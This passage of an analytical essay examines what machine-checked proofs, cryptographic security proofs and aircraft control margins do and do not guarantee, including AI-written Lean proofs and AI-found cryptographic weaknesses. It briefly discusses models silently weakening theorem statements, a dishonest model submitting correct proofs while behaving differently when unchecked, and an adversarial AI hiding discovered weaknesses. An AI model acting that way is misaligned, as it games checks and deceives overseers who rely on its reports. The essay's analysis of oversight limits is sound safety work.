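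The blog's best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable evidence because if someone had defined one sporadic group wrongly, that group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a proof doesn't rule out a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove, such as a definition of "simple" that left out some of the groups mathematicians want to classify.

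Sometimes nobody has formalised the main theorem. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena reports that in around 38 of the 290 with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI published the code alongside the papers without claiming that it proved more than this, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that the main theorem had been checked.

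A proof checker can confirm a theorem even when the written proof supplied for it is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a bad argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When they told the model to turn this argument into a Lean proof, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

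Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. At one step, the paper controls m derivatives of a function (its rates of change, rates of change of those, and so on) using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs m + 5. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean verifies the final theorem, but they argue that it does not verify the paper's intermediate steps, which other mathematicians may want to reuse.

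### AI as the author of proofs

People used to write almost all machine-checked proofs. Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres, says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that it took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, since AI-written proofs tend to be long-winded, but human effort has fallen enormously.

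AI has also written proofs about software. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a developer of CertiRocq, another verified compiler, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 proved one of the compiler's passes correct in about four days. The proof was 7,800 lines long, and a comparable one had taken the developer several months by hand. The developer gave advice when Claude got stuck but wrote no proof code. A presentation on Lean's website reports that Ilya Sergey, working with Claude, proved properties of a safety check for the programming language Move in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

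Part of this division of labour predates capable AI. In *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, Hartnett describes how the mathematician Terence Tao organised volunteers to formalise a new proof in 2023. Tao split it into lemmas of about five lines each, and people claimed the ones they wanted to prove. Lean checked their work, so Tao didn't have to, and he wrote little of the code. He concluded that a mathematician could lead such a project without being a skilled Lean programmer, but would probably need to know enough Lean to state the lemmas. AI systems have now largely replaced the volunteers. In Tau Ceti, a library with more than three million lines of Lean, people direct and review the plans and AIs write everything else.

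People still supply the logic. Lean's rules descend from work that Bertrand Russell began in 1903, and human programmers wrote the official checker. Con-leche shows that an AI can write a checker too, though its developers still judge it against human mathematics. Deciding what the theorem should say is the riskiest task for people to hand over. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models sometimes silently weaken a statement to make it easier to prove. If the same model wrote the statement, the proof and the explanation for human readers, those readers would have little protection against this.

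Some mathematicians want more than a certificate. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this belief basically an appeal to authority. He would claim to know they are true only after studying the proofs and being convinced. This is a reasonable standard for understanding mathematics but too strict for guarantees in general, since it would also exclude the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples.

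### What an accepted proof leaves open

A proof checker certifies one answer to one formal question, not the system that produced the answer. If a model wrote a correct proof and later a false one that exploited the checker, the first proof would still be valid. A long run of accepted proofs may be evidence that a model is skilled. It is very weak evidence about how the model behaves when nothing checks its output, because a dishonest model that could not fool the checker would also have to submit correct proofs.

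The checker for Pythagorean triples works because the whole question can be written as logical clauses about which numbers are red and which are blue. Most useful actions have effects that nobody has stated formally, so a checker could confirm equations about a new drug but could not certify that the drug helps patients.

A correct proof is not necessarily safe to compile or publish. When Anthropic asked the mathematician behind the Xena post to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician first put the 13 million lines in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because compiling Lean code runs programs that could in theory delete files. A correct proof that some fast method breaks a widely used cipher would pass every checker but could be unsafe to publish.

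## Security proofs in cryptography

Cipher designers have to assume that some attackers will be better mathematicians than they are, own more computers and still be trying decades later. Their guarantees therefore have to cover attacks that the designers could not have thought of. Of all the precedents, a security proof looks most like a guarantee against a superhuman adversary, but it also depends most on unproved beliefs.

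### Secrecy against unlimited computation

The security of one cipher, the one-time pad, does not depend on such beliefs. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message. The sender compares each bit of the message with the matching bit of the key and writes 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. With the message 1011 and the key 0110, the ciphertext (the encrypted message) is 1101. The receiver repeats the operation on the ciphertext with the same key and recovers 1011.

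An eavesdropper who intercepts 1101 can try all 16 keys and will learn nothing, because each key gives a different message and every four-bit message turns up exactly once. Claude Shannon published the general proof in 1949. For every n-bit message m and ciphertext c:

- P(the ciphertext is c, given that the message is m) = 2<sup>−n</sup>

The right-hand side is the same for every m, so seeing c gives no evidence for one message over another. The theorem holds regardless of the eavesdropper's intelligence or computing power.

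Shannon proved that any cipher with this property needs a key at least as long as the message. With three-bit keys, the ciphertext 1101 would have at most eight decryptions, so an eavesdropper could rule out at least eight of the 16 possible four-bit messages. Two people who want to exchange a four-gigabyte film must already share four gigabytes of secret key, and they can never use it again. If they encrypt two messages with the same key, an eavesdropper can compare the ciphertexts bit by bit, which cancels the key and leaves a mixture of the two messages. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviet Union had issued duplicate pads.

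Shannon's theorem covers only secrecy. An attacker who knows which bit of an order means "buy" or "sell" can switch one to the other by flipping that bit in the ciphertext, even without being able to read the order.

### Security as a game

Practical ciphers protect any amount of data with a short key, often 128 bits. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key, so the guarantee can only cover attackers with a feasible amount of it. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try all 2<sup>128</sup>, but this does not rule out a faster attack.

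In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali worked out what a cipher should guarantee against such an attacker. It is not enough that the attacker can't recover the whole message, since a cipher could meet that condition and still reveal half of it. Goldwasser and Micali required that the ciphertext should not help the attacker compute anything at all about the message, apart from its length. They called this semantic security. Cryptographers usually work with an equivalent game:

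1. A referee generates the keys and gives the attacker the public key, which anyone may use to encrypt.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length.
3. The referee tosses a coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

A scheme is secure if no attacker with feasible computing power can do noticeably better than blind guessing, which wins half the time. The definition does not specify how the attacker chooses a guess, so it covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

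The definition also excludes some schemes that look sensible. If a public-key scheme always encrypts the same message in the same way, the attacker can encrypt both messages and see which result matches the ciphertext. A secure scheme therefore has to add fresh randomness each time.

Other games give the attacker more power. In one, the attacker can have any ciphertext decrypted except the one it is trying to break. In the game for digital signatures, the attacker can request signatures on any messages and wins by forging a valid signature on a message it hasn't had signed. Each game is a specification in which cryptographers define what the attacker may do and what counts as a win.

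### Proof by reduction

A proof without assumptions that a public-key scheme meets its security definition would imply that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. Cryptographers don't know how to prove this, so they instead prove a reduction, which shows that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve some problem believed to be hard. The belief that no feasible computation solves that problem is called a hardness assumption.

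In RSA signatures, for example, the signer multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product N. The hard problem is to find, for a given number y, a number x whose cube leaves the remainder y when divided by N. This is easy with the primes, but nobody knows a feasible method without them. To sign a message, the signer turns it into a number using a public procedure called a hash function, then finds a cube root of that number in this sense. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it.

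Suppose a forger asks for the hashes of q messages and then forges a signature with probability ε. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway showed in 1996 how to turn this forger into a solver for the cube-root problem. The solver is given y and runs the forger, pretending to be both the signer and the hash function:

1. It secretly picks one of the q hash requests at random and answers it with y.
2. For every other request, it picks a random x, answers with the remainder of x³, and remembers x.
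3. When the forger asks for a signature, it hands over the remembered x. If the forger asks for a signature on the message it picked in step 1, it gives up.
4. If the forger forges a signature on the message from step 1, that signature is a cube root of y, and the solver has its answer.

Every hash looks random, so the forger can't tell which message the solver picked. Its forgery has a 1 in q chance of being for that message, so the solver succeeds with probability ε/q. If no solver with similar resources can succeed with a probability above δ, then:

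- ε/q ≤ δ, so ε ≤ q × δ

Suppose that δ is 2<sup>−128</sup> and the forger makes 2<sup>40</sup> hash requests, about a trillion. The proof then limits the forger's chance of success to 2<sup>40</sup> × 2<sup>−128</sup> = 2<sup>−88</sup>, which reduces the guarantee from 128 bits to 88. A forger with enough hardware for 2<sup>60</sup> requests would reduce it to 68 bits.

To make up for the 40 lost bits, the signer would need a cube-root problem with 168 bits of security. The US standards agency NIST equates 128 bits with a 3,072-bit N and 192 bits with a 7,680-bit N, so the signer would need a much longer N, which would slow down signing. Many designers keep the shorter N and hope that the loss reflects the proof technique, not a real weakness. In 2000, Jean-Sébastien Coron found a better reduction, in which the loss depends on the number of signatures instead of the number of hashes an attacker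 computes. This helps because the signer can limit only the number of signatures.

The proof also treats the hash function as a source of random answers that the forger can only query. Real hash functions are public programs. In 1998, Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed artificial schemes that are secure with a random source but insecure with any real hash function.

### Proofs that were wrong

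Bellare and Rogaway also designed OAEP, a way of padding messages before RSA encryption, and published it with a security proof in 1994. Cryptographers took the proof to cover attackers who can have other ciphertexts decrypted, and OAEP went into widely used standards. In 2001, Victor Shoup showed that the proof did not cover these attackers and that no proof of the same general kind could. Other cryptographers soon found a proof specific to RSA, but it guarantees less security for a given key size. Users had relied on the wrong proof for seven years and were lucky that the scheme was sound.

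Rogaway published OCB2, a method of encrypting and authenticating data, in 2004 with a security proof, and it became an international standard. In 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu discovered that an attacker who obtains one suitably chosen encrypted message can forge another with certainty. Others soon extended the attack to reading messages. The proof combined two ways of using the underlying cipher, a combination that is secure only under conditions that OCB2 did not meet. The attack was within the proof's security model and did not involve breaking the cipher, so the theorem was false, and experts had missed this for 14 years.

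AI systems are now finding similar faults quickly. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, describes AI agents that propose and test attacks before a researcher reviews them. Eight published constructions failed at their stated parameters or claims. One was a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, that its owner could open to reveal any message. Another was a hash function for signatures that gave two readable messages of equal length the same hash, so a signature on one would also be valid for the other. In all eight cases, the fault was in what the designers had built on the hardness assumption, and the attacks did not break the assumption itself.

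### Attacks outside the game

A correct proof covers only the attacks its game allows. In 1996, Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could work out secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to use them. The games of the time gave the attacker answers but not how long each one took. In 2001, James Manger found that some programs using OAEP responded differently when a decrypted number was too large. An attacker could decrypt a message protected by a 1,024-bit key by sending about a thousand altered ciphertexts and watching the responses. OAEP's repaired proof does not rule out this attack, because its game has only one kind of rejection.

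Murray and van Oorschot think the word "secure" causes confusion. Most people take it to mean safe against every attack, while researchers usually mean safe against an attacker with specified powers of computation and observation. They illustrate the difference with a line of code that checks whether a position is inside an array before reading it. A proof could have shown that this line affects only the parts of the processor's cache that hold its own variables. The proof would have been valid, but its model of the processor would have been wrong, because processors may read the array before the check has finished. Spectre, an attack made public in January 2018, exploits this behavior.

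### Assumptions that fell

SIKE was a method for agreeing on a secret key, designed to withstand quantum computers. It relied on the difficulty of finding a hidden map between two elliptic curves, even when the attacker knows what the map does to certain points. NIST advanced it to a fourth round of evaluation in July 2022. Later that month, after researchers had studied the underlying idea for 11 years, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack combines the information about those points with a 1997 theorem unrelated to cryptography. Nobody knows an efficient attack on the problem when that information is unavailable.

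A reduction turns an attack on a scheme into a solution to the hard problem the scheme is based on, but a solution to the problem may not yield an attack on the scheme. When the assumption that the problem is hard proves false, the scheme loses its guarantee but may still be hard to break. In SIKE's case, the scheme was broken as well.

AI systems began to find weaknesses of this kind in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found mathematical flaws in cryptographic algorithms, whereas its earlier discoveries had been programming errors. One was HAWK, a signature scheme that uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry in the lattice that nobody had noticed. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, writes that HAWK had survived two years of expert review and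 that the model worked largely alone for about 60 hours. The attack cut the work needed to recover a key for the smallest test version from about 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of 67 million. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), it took 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. HAWK was then still a candidate for standardisation, but Birch reports that its designers have since withdrawn it.

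The same model improved an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and the new attack on a seven-round version is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous one. The attack still requires encrypting an impractical number of messages chosen by the attacker, and it does not affect the full cipher. AES has no reduction to an older mathematical problem, so people trust it only because decades of attacks have failed to break the full cipher.

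On 30 November, Anthropic published four AI-written papers on lattices. One describes a quantum attack on the structured lattices behind ML-KEM, the key-agreement standard that Cryspen's library implements. Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations to break the smallest version of ML-KEM, making it much worse than existing attacks.

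The result affects how security grows with size. For a fixed number of components, each of size n, the attack's running time grows roughly like n<sup>log n</sup>. Without hidden constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the running time from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>81</sup>, while a cost of 2<sup>n</sup> would rise from 2<sup>256</sup> to 2<sup>512</sup>. ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and adds components to increase security, so the speedup doesn't apply to it directly. CIRG expects improvements to the attack and recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography. Lean has checked all the proofs, but Martin notes that only AI models have compared the formal statements with the papers.

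On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods. Outsiders can't yet judge how bad the weaknesses are. NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

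In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that such discoveries strengthen the field, and that confidence should come from systems' ability to withstand scrutiny and adapt to new ones. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the history supports her, since cryptographers have repeatedly replaced broken schemes. This approach works only if someone friendly finds the weakness first, or at least if the damage can be repaired.

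### The refutation of the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses

In October, an AI also refuted two hypotheses that many theorists had relied on. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook methods take about n³ steps. After decades of failed attempts, theorists hypothesized that neither exponent could be lowered, and used reductions to show that many other problems were hard if the hypotheses were true.

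*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents algorithms that solve 3SUM in n<sup>1.9992</sup> steps and all-pairs shortest paths in n<sup>2.9995</sup> steps. The central algorithm multiplies a tall, thin table of numbers by a short, wide one, but computes only the entries it needs. It adapts a 1982 method by skipping any branch of the calculation that doesn't contribute to those entries. Theorists had already reduced 3SUM and shortest paths to a problem this algorithm solves, in order to show that this problem was hard. Many regarded it as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. The same reductions now gave faster algorithms for 3SUM, shortest paths and the many problems equivalent to either of them. Theorists had shown some other problems only to be at least as hard as these two. The reductions don't provide faster algorithms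 for those problems, but they are no longer evidence that those problems are hard.

Ignoring constant factors, the 3SUM algorithm saves only a factor of n<sup>0.0008</sup>, which is less than 2% for a billion numbers. To halve the work, n would have to be 2<sup>1250</sup> for 3SUM, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and 2<sup>2000</sup> for shortest paths. The constant factors are also enormous, so the new algorithms are slower than the old ones on any real input.

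No widely used cipher depends on these hypotheses, but some proposals in fine-grained cryptography do. *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith, 2026) explains that schemes in this field need to be secure only against attackers who do moderately more work than honest users. In Ralph Merkle's 1978 key agreement, users who do N steps of work are safe from attackers who do much less than N². The field's aim is to rely on weaker assumptions than ordinary cryptography does.

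Rio LaVigne, Andrea Lincoln and Virginia Vassilevska Williams proposed a key exchange of this kind in 2019. It relies on the difficulty of Zero-k-Clique, the problem of finding k points in a network whose connecting links have weights that add up to zero. The new algorithm refutes the standard hypothesis about this problem too. *New Techniques for Proving Fine-Grained Average-Case Hardness* (2020) mentions this scheme alongside fine-grained proofs of work, which let someone prove they have spent computing time. Marshall Ball and colleagues had based versions of these proofs on the problems 3SUM, shortest paths and Orthogonal Vectors.

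These results do not make the schemes practical to attack. Designers could perhaps prove slightly weaker guarantees by assuming slightly smaller exponents, but an exponent of 2.998 would be an arbitrary assumption, unlike the original one that brute force is the best method.

An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to verify and improve cryptographic constructions based on Zero-k-Clique. Claude instead found the algorithm that refutes the assumption behind them, in a session with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who simplified and extended the result, had tried similar approaches without success.

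Later that month, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the conjecture that the running time of any algorithm for satisfying logical clauses grows exponentially. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses. Researchers have nevertheless already used the result to derive slightly faster attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers, according to CIRG. The refutation also removed the main reason to believe that Orthogonal Vectors is hard, although nobody has found a faster algorithm for that problem.

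These results are weak evidence about whether AES or ML-KEM will be broken. The 3SUM hypothesis was about an exact exponent, and a change of 0.04% was enough to refute it, while a cipher with 128 bits of security could lose a few bits and still be safe. But the results show that decades of failed attempts by experts to solve a problem are weaker evidence of its hardness than many experts thought. Couteau and colleagues suggest choosing assumptions whose failure would at least produce useful algorithms, and propose a scheme that relies on the difficulty of solving large systems of linear equations. The scheme's security gap depends on how fast computers can multiply matrices, and OpenAI recently announced a reduction in the exponent for matrix multiplication from about 2.37 to 2.25.

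### Is "provable security" worth the name?

Neal Koblitz, who co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes made the best-known case against the field's claims in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, published in 2007. They objected that calling these results proofs of security gives users more confidence than the theorems justify. Proofs are long, few people check them, and an error in the proof for OAEP went unnoticed for years. Designers also often choose key lengths as if reductions lost no security. In a follow-up, they calculated that a famous proof for a random-number generator, applied at commonly recommended settings, ruled out only attackers with less than one step of computing time.

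They also argued that a proof can make a scheme worse. In 2005, Hugo Krawczyk published HMQV, a revision of an older key-agreement protocol. He dropped a check on incoming public keys because the proof seemed to show it was unnecessary. Menezes found errors in the proof and attacks that the check would have prevented.

Goldreich replied in a 2006 essay that a few wrong proofs are no argument against proving things, and that without precise definitions cryptographers could not say what a scheme is supposed to achieve. Ivan Damgård was more conciliatory and agreed that authors should state more carefully what their theorems imply in practice. Defenders also point out that even a reduction with a large loss rules out whole classes of design error. An attacker who cannot break RSA has to attack the signature scheme above through the hash function or something outside the game.

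The objection about errors is weaker than it was. In 2011, Gilles Barthe and colleagues published a computer-checked proof of OAEP's security, and a proof checker would very probably have rejected the argument for OCB2. The objection about lossy reductions still stands, since a checker will accept a useless bound if the arithmetic is right. Checkers also can't determine whether the security game matches real-world conditions or whether the problem the proof assumes to be hard actually is.

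### Christiano's comparison with early cryptography

Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning language models at OpenAI, has compared his research method with the early days of modern cryptography. He proposes a way to train an AI, looks for a plausible story in which it produces a dangerous system, and changes the proposal to block that story. By his account, early cryptographers told stories about how someone might learn a secret. Those stories eventually became definitions such as semantic security, and cryptographers still return to such stories when they need a new definition.

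Wei Dai, who wrote the widely used cryptographic library Crypto++, said the comparison had made him much more pessimistic about alignment because systems with security proofs keep failing. He asked why it had not done the same to Christiano. Christiano wasn't sure, but his impression was that theorists can usually describe possible attacks on a practical system well before anyone carries them out, and that people leave the gaps open because they have other priorities. As a test, he suggested comparing SSH, a protocol for logging into remote computers, with a paper that proves it secure. He guessed that people already knew of important weaknesses in the proof's model, or that an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort. He said he might become more pessimistic if someone took him through cases where an analysis had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

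Christiano's answer fits some of the failures better than others. Cryptographers had stated SIKE's assumption openly, so anyone could have named its collapse as a risk. Timing attacks surprised people in 1996, but theorists have looked for them ever since. OCB2 is the kind of case Christiano said might change his mind, because it failed inside the model, through an error in a short proof that specialists had read for years. Alignment researchers have less practice with their definitions than cryptographers had in 2004, so they should expect more such errors. Machine-checked proofs would help, but only once the definitions are precise enough to formalise.

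Dai also asked whether Christiano would want alignment proofs, similar to security proofs, before letting an AI become superintelligent. Christiano said he would want proofs of whichever key properties can be proved, along with attempts to make the system fail and tests of each claim the argument relies on. So he was not proposing to rely only on the absence of a failure story.

Christiano was also unsure about the comparison itself. Cryptographers defend against existing adversaries, while alignment researchers are mainly trying not to create one, and he did not know whether the two problems behave alike.

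### Where the comparison fails

In every cryptographic game, the defender has a secret that the attacker lacks. An RSA signer, for example, knows two primes, and the whole guarantee depends on the attacker not knowing them. Designers can therefore allow for an attacker who has read every paper on the scheme and is far cleverer than they are. Overseers of an AI have no comparable secret that would make its good actions possible and its bad ones infeasible.

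Digital signatures, like the seL4 kernel, don't guarantee that a permitted action is good. They can stop outsiders from forging a company's payment orders, but an AI that the company allows to sign orders could still make a disastrous payment.

Cipher designers also know that the key and the message have to stay hidden, and they can define an attacker's success as correctly guessing the result of a coin toss. Nobody can yet define a harmful plan that precisely, so a security proof for an AI would lack an equivalent definition of failure.

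Even with a definition, a reduction would need a hard problem. Cryptography relies on tasks that are easy for one party and infeasible for everyone else, such as finding cube roots modulo a product of two large primes, which is easy only for someone who knows the primes. An equivalent theorem for AI would be that any system able to produce a harmful plan that passes its overseers' checks could also solve some problem believed to be infeasible. Nobody knows of such a problem, and there is little reason to expect one, because harmful plans don't seem harder to find than safe ones. A capable chemist can design a medicine or a poison with much the same skills. Vanessa Kosoy, who takes cryptography as a model for alignment theory, hopes for theorems of similar rigour, but rigour alone would not supply the hard problem that a reduction needs.

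Finally, cryptography relies on people to find bad assumptions and report them. In 2026, the public learned about new weaknesses because the companies running the AI models chose to disclose them. If the AI were the adversary, it might find such a weakness first and would have good reason not to report it.

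## Control of aircraft that no pilot could stabilise by hand

One false assumption can void the guarantee a software proof provides. Control engineers need guarantees that hold even when their assumptions are slightly wrong, because their equations for an aircraft are never exactly right. They prove that a control system keeps the aircraft described by the equations stable, then calculate how much the real aircraft can differ from the equations before it goes out of control.

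### Why engineers build unstable aircraft

An aircraft's weight acts at its centre of gravity, and its lift effectively acts at a point called the centre of pressure. If the lift acts behind the weight, a gust that raises the nose also increases the lift, which pushes the nose back down. If the lift acts ahead of the weight, the extra lift pushes the nose further up, and the deviation keeps growing.

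The control engineer Stein (2003) explains in *Respect the Unstable* that the tail of a stable aircraft has to push downwards to balance the lift. The wings must then support this force as well as the aircraft's weight, and the tail itself adds weight. A less stable aircraft has less of this extra load to carry and can respond faster to its controls. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was unstable, but its deviations grew slowly enough for a pilot to correct them.

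The designers of NASA's X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings, wanted it to be slightly unstable at supersonic speeds. But at subsonic speeds a wing's centre of pressure is much further forward, which made the aircraft highly unstable.

### Feedback and delay

Feedback means measuring a deviation and acting to reduce it. Let x be the angle between where the nose points and where it should point, x′ the rate at which x changes, and u the correction from the control surfaces (the movable parts of the wings and tail). A very simple model is:

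- x′ = ax + u

A plant model is the set of equations that describe what a controller acts on. In this model, an uncorrected deviation grows exponentially, doubling every (ln 2)/a seconds. If it doubles every 0.15 seconds, a is 0.693/0.15, or about 4.6 per second. A one-degree deviation would then reach about 100 degrees within a second, if the aircraft held together and the equation still applied.

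Suppose the controller applies a correction proportional to the deviation, u = −kx, where k is the gain. The equation becomes x′ = (a − k)x, so the deviation shrinks whenever k is greater than a.

Real corrections arrive late. If the delay is τ seconds, the controller responds to the deviation as it was τ seconds ago:

- x′(t) = ax(t) − kx(t − τ)

If k is too small, the deviation outgrows the corrections. If k is too large, each correction overshoots because it is out of date, and the nose swings further each time. Between these extremes lies the gain at which the swings stay the same size forever. Putting a steady swing of frequency ω into the equation gives a = k cos ωτ and ω = k sin ωτ, and dividing the second by the first gives:

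- tan ωτ = ω/a

The tangent of an angle between 0° and 90° is always larger than the angle itself (in radians), so ω/a must be larger than ωτ. The delay τ must therefore be less than 1/a, about 0.22 seconds here, and no gain can stabilise the system if the delay is longer.

| Delay | Gains that stabilise the aircraft |
|---|---|
| None | Anything above 4.6 |
| 0.025 seconds | 4.6 to about 60 |
| 0.1 seconds | 4.6 to 12.9 |
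| 0.2 seconds | 4.6 to 5.2 |
| 0.22 seconds or more | None |

A computer that updates its commands 40 times a second can easily stabilise the aircraft. A person waiting for a signal usually takes about 0.2 seconds to start responding, and a pilot would also have to notice an unexpected deviation, judge its size, move the control stick and wait for the surfaces to turn. Anticipating helps a little, as it does when people balance a broomstick on one hand. But short sticks fall faster than long ones. Stein calculates that flying the X-29 by hand at its most unstable would be like balancing a stick one foot long, and no pilot could keep that up for long.

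### Lyapunov functions and stability margins

Control engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero when the system is where it should be, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the system runs. For the example without delay, V = x² will do:

- V′ = 2xx′ = 2(a − k)x²

When k is greater than a, this is negative for every nonzero deviation, so every deviation shrinks towards zero. The argument covers every starting angle without simulation. It resembles Turing's proof that his loop ends, in which n − r falls on each pass.

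The proof assumes that the control surfaces can supply corrections of any size. Suppose they can turn the nose back at no more than 23 degrees a second. At a deviation of 5 degrees, the instability pushes the nose away at 4.6 × 5 = 23 degrees a second, which cancels the strongest possible correction. Beyond 5 degrees, V grows whatever the controller does. Stein stresses that every unstable system with limited controls can be stable only within some region. A large enough gust or command will push it out of that region.

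A stability margin is the amount by which the real system may depart from its model before a stable loop becomes unstable. With a gain of 8 and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the aircraft stays stable if its control surfaces are up to 42% weaker or 61% stronger than in the model. If only the delay differs, it can be up to 46 milliseconds longer. Engineers call the allowance for control strength the gain margin. They express the allowance for delay as an angle, called the phase margin, with 360° for one complete oscillation.

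Each of these margins allows for only one kind of error. Grauer (2025) points out in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* that an aircraft with slightly weak control surfaces and a slightly long delay could lose control even though either error alone would be harmless. Engineers therefore also use a combined measure of how close the loop is to instability.

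### The X-29 and the limits on any controller

Three digital computers, each with an analogue backup, controlled the X-29 and adjusted its control surfaces up to 40 times a second, according to NASA (2021). Stein gives the growth rate of its instability in the worst conditions as 6 per second, so an uncorrected deviation would double about every 0.12 seconds. Several teams designed control laws for the aircraft, but none could reach the stability margins that the US military normally requires, and they argued for years about what the others were doing wrong.

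Stein later showed that no team was to blame, using a theorem by the engineer Hendrik Bode. The theorem concerns sensitivity, S, which is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance. S depends on how rapidly the disturbance varies, and feedback helps where S is below 1 and does harm where it is above 1. For an aircraft with a single unstable rate p, the theorem is:

- ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> ln|S(ω)| dω = πp

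This result holds for every linear controller that stabilises the aircraft, provided that neither the controller nor the aircraft responds much to very rapid signals. For a stable aircraft the total is zero, so any improvement at some frequencies comes with an equal deterioration at others. For an unstable aircraft, the deterioration must exceed the improvement. Stein calls this quantity "dirt", because a designer can shovel it from one frequency to another but can't get rid of it.

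The dirt would do little harm if designers could spread it thinly over an unlimited range of frequencies. But hardware responds predictably only up to a certain frequency, which Stein put at 40 radians per second for the X-29 (about six swings a second). If the designers want good control of disturbances up to 3 radians per second, the lowest peak that S can have is roughly:

- e<sup>(πp + 3)/40</sup> = e<sup>(18.8 + 3)/40</sup> ≈ 1.7

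The feedback therefore has to magnify some disturbances by about 70%. Stein worked out a realistic control loop on this basis, and its phase margin was at most 35°, short of the usual requirement of 45°. Designers are also usually required to provide a gain margin of 6 decibels, which means that the aircraft must stay stable even if its controls are twice or half as strong as expected. The X-29 could fly only because the authorities made an exception to these requirements.

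Grauer has since checked this with detailed models of the aircraft. At 90% of the speed of sound and 8,000 feet, the phase margin was indeed 35°, equivalent to about 43 milliseconds of extra delay. The controls could have been 54% weaker or 78% stronger than modelled without making the aircraft unstable, so it also missed the gain requirement. It met both requirements at low speed.

But Grauer also found that the 40-radian limit came from the combination of the control law and the hydraulic actuators, which move the control surfaces. Stein had attributed it to the bending of the airframe and the speed of the computers. The designers had already raised the limit from about 25 by adding a correction to the feedback. So although Bode's theorem applies to every linear controller, the number Stein put into it depended partly on which controller the engineers had chosen. Grauer considers Stein's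 calculation a useful guide to what is hard but too imprecise to design with.

Bosworth and Cox (1989) explain in *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft* that the X-29A's designers put stability ahead of pleasant handling because their initial models were rather uncertain. Engineers then used flight tests to confirm or correct the models, and used the improved versions to tune the controls. They also measured the stability margins in flight. The programme ended in 1992 after 374 test flights without an accident.

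### The X-15, the Gripen and the 737 MAX

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. The aircraft flew from dense air to the edge of space, where control surfaces have almost no effect, so no single gain suited the whole flight. This X-15 had an adaptive control system, which raised its own gain until it detected a slight oscillation and then lowered it. Adams strayed from his heading and went into a spin at 230,000 feet, at nearly five times the speed of sound. The aircraft came out of the spin upside down and diving. The control system then fell into a continuous oscillation and did not lower its gain enough as the air thickened.

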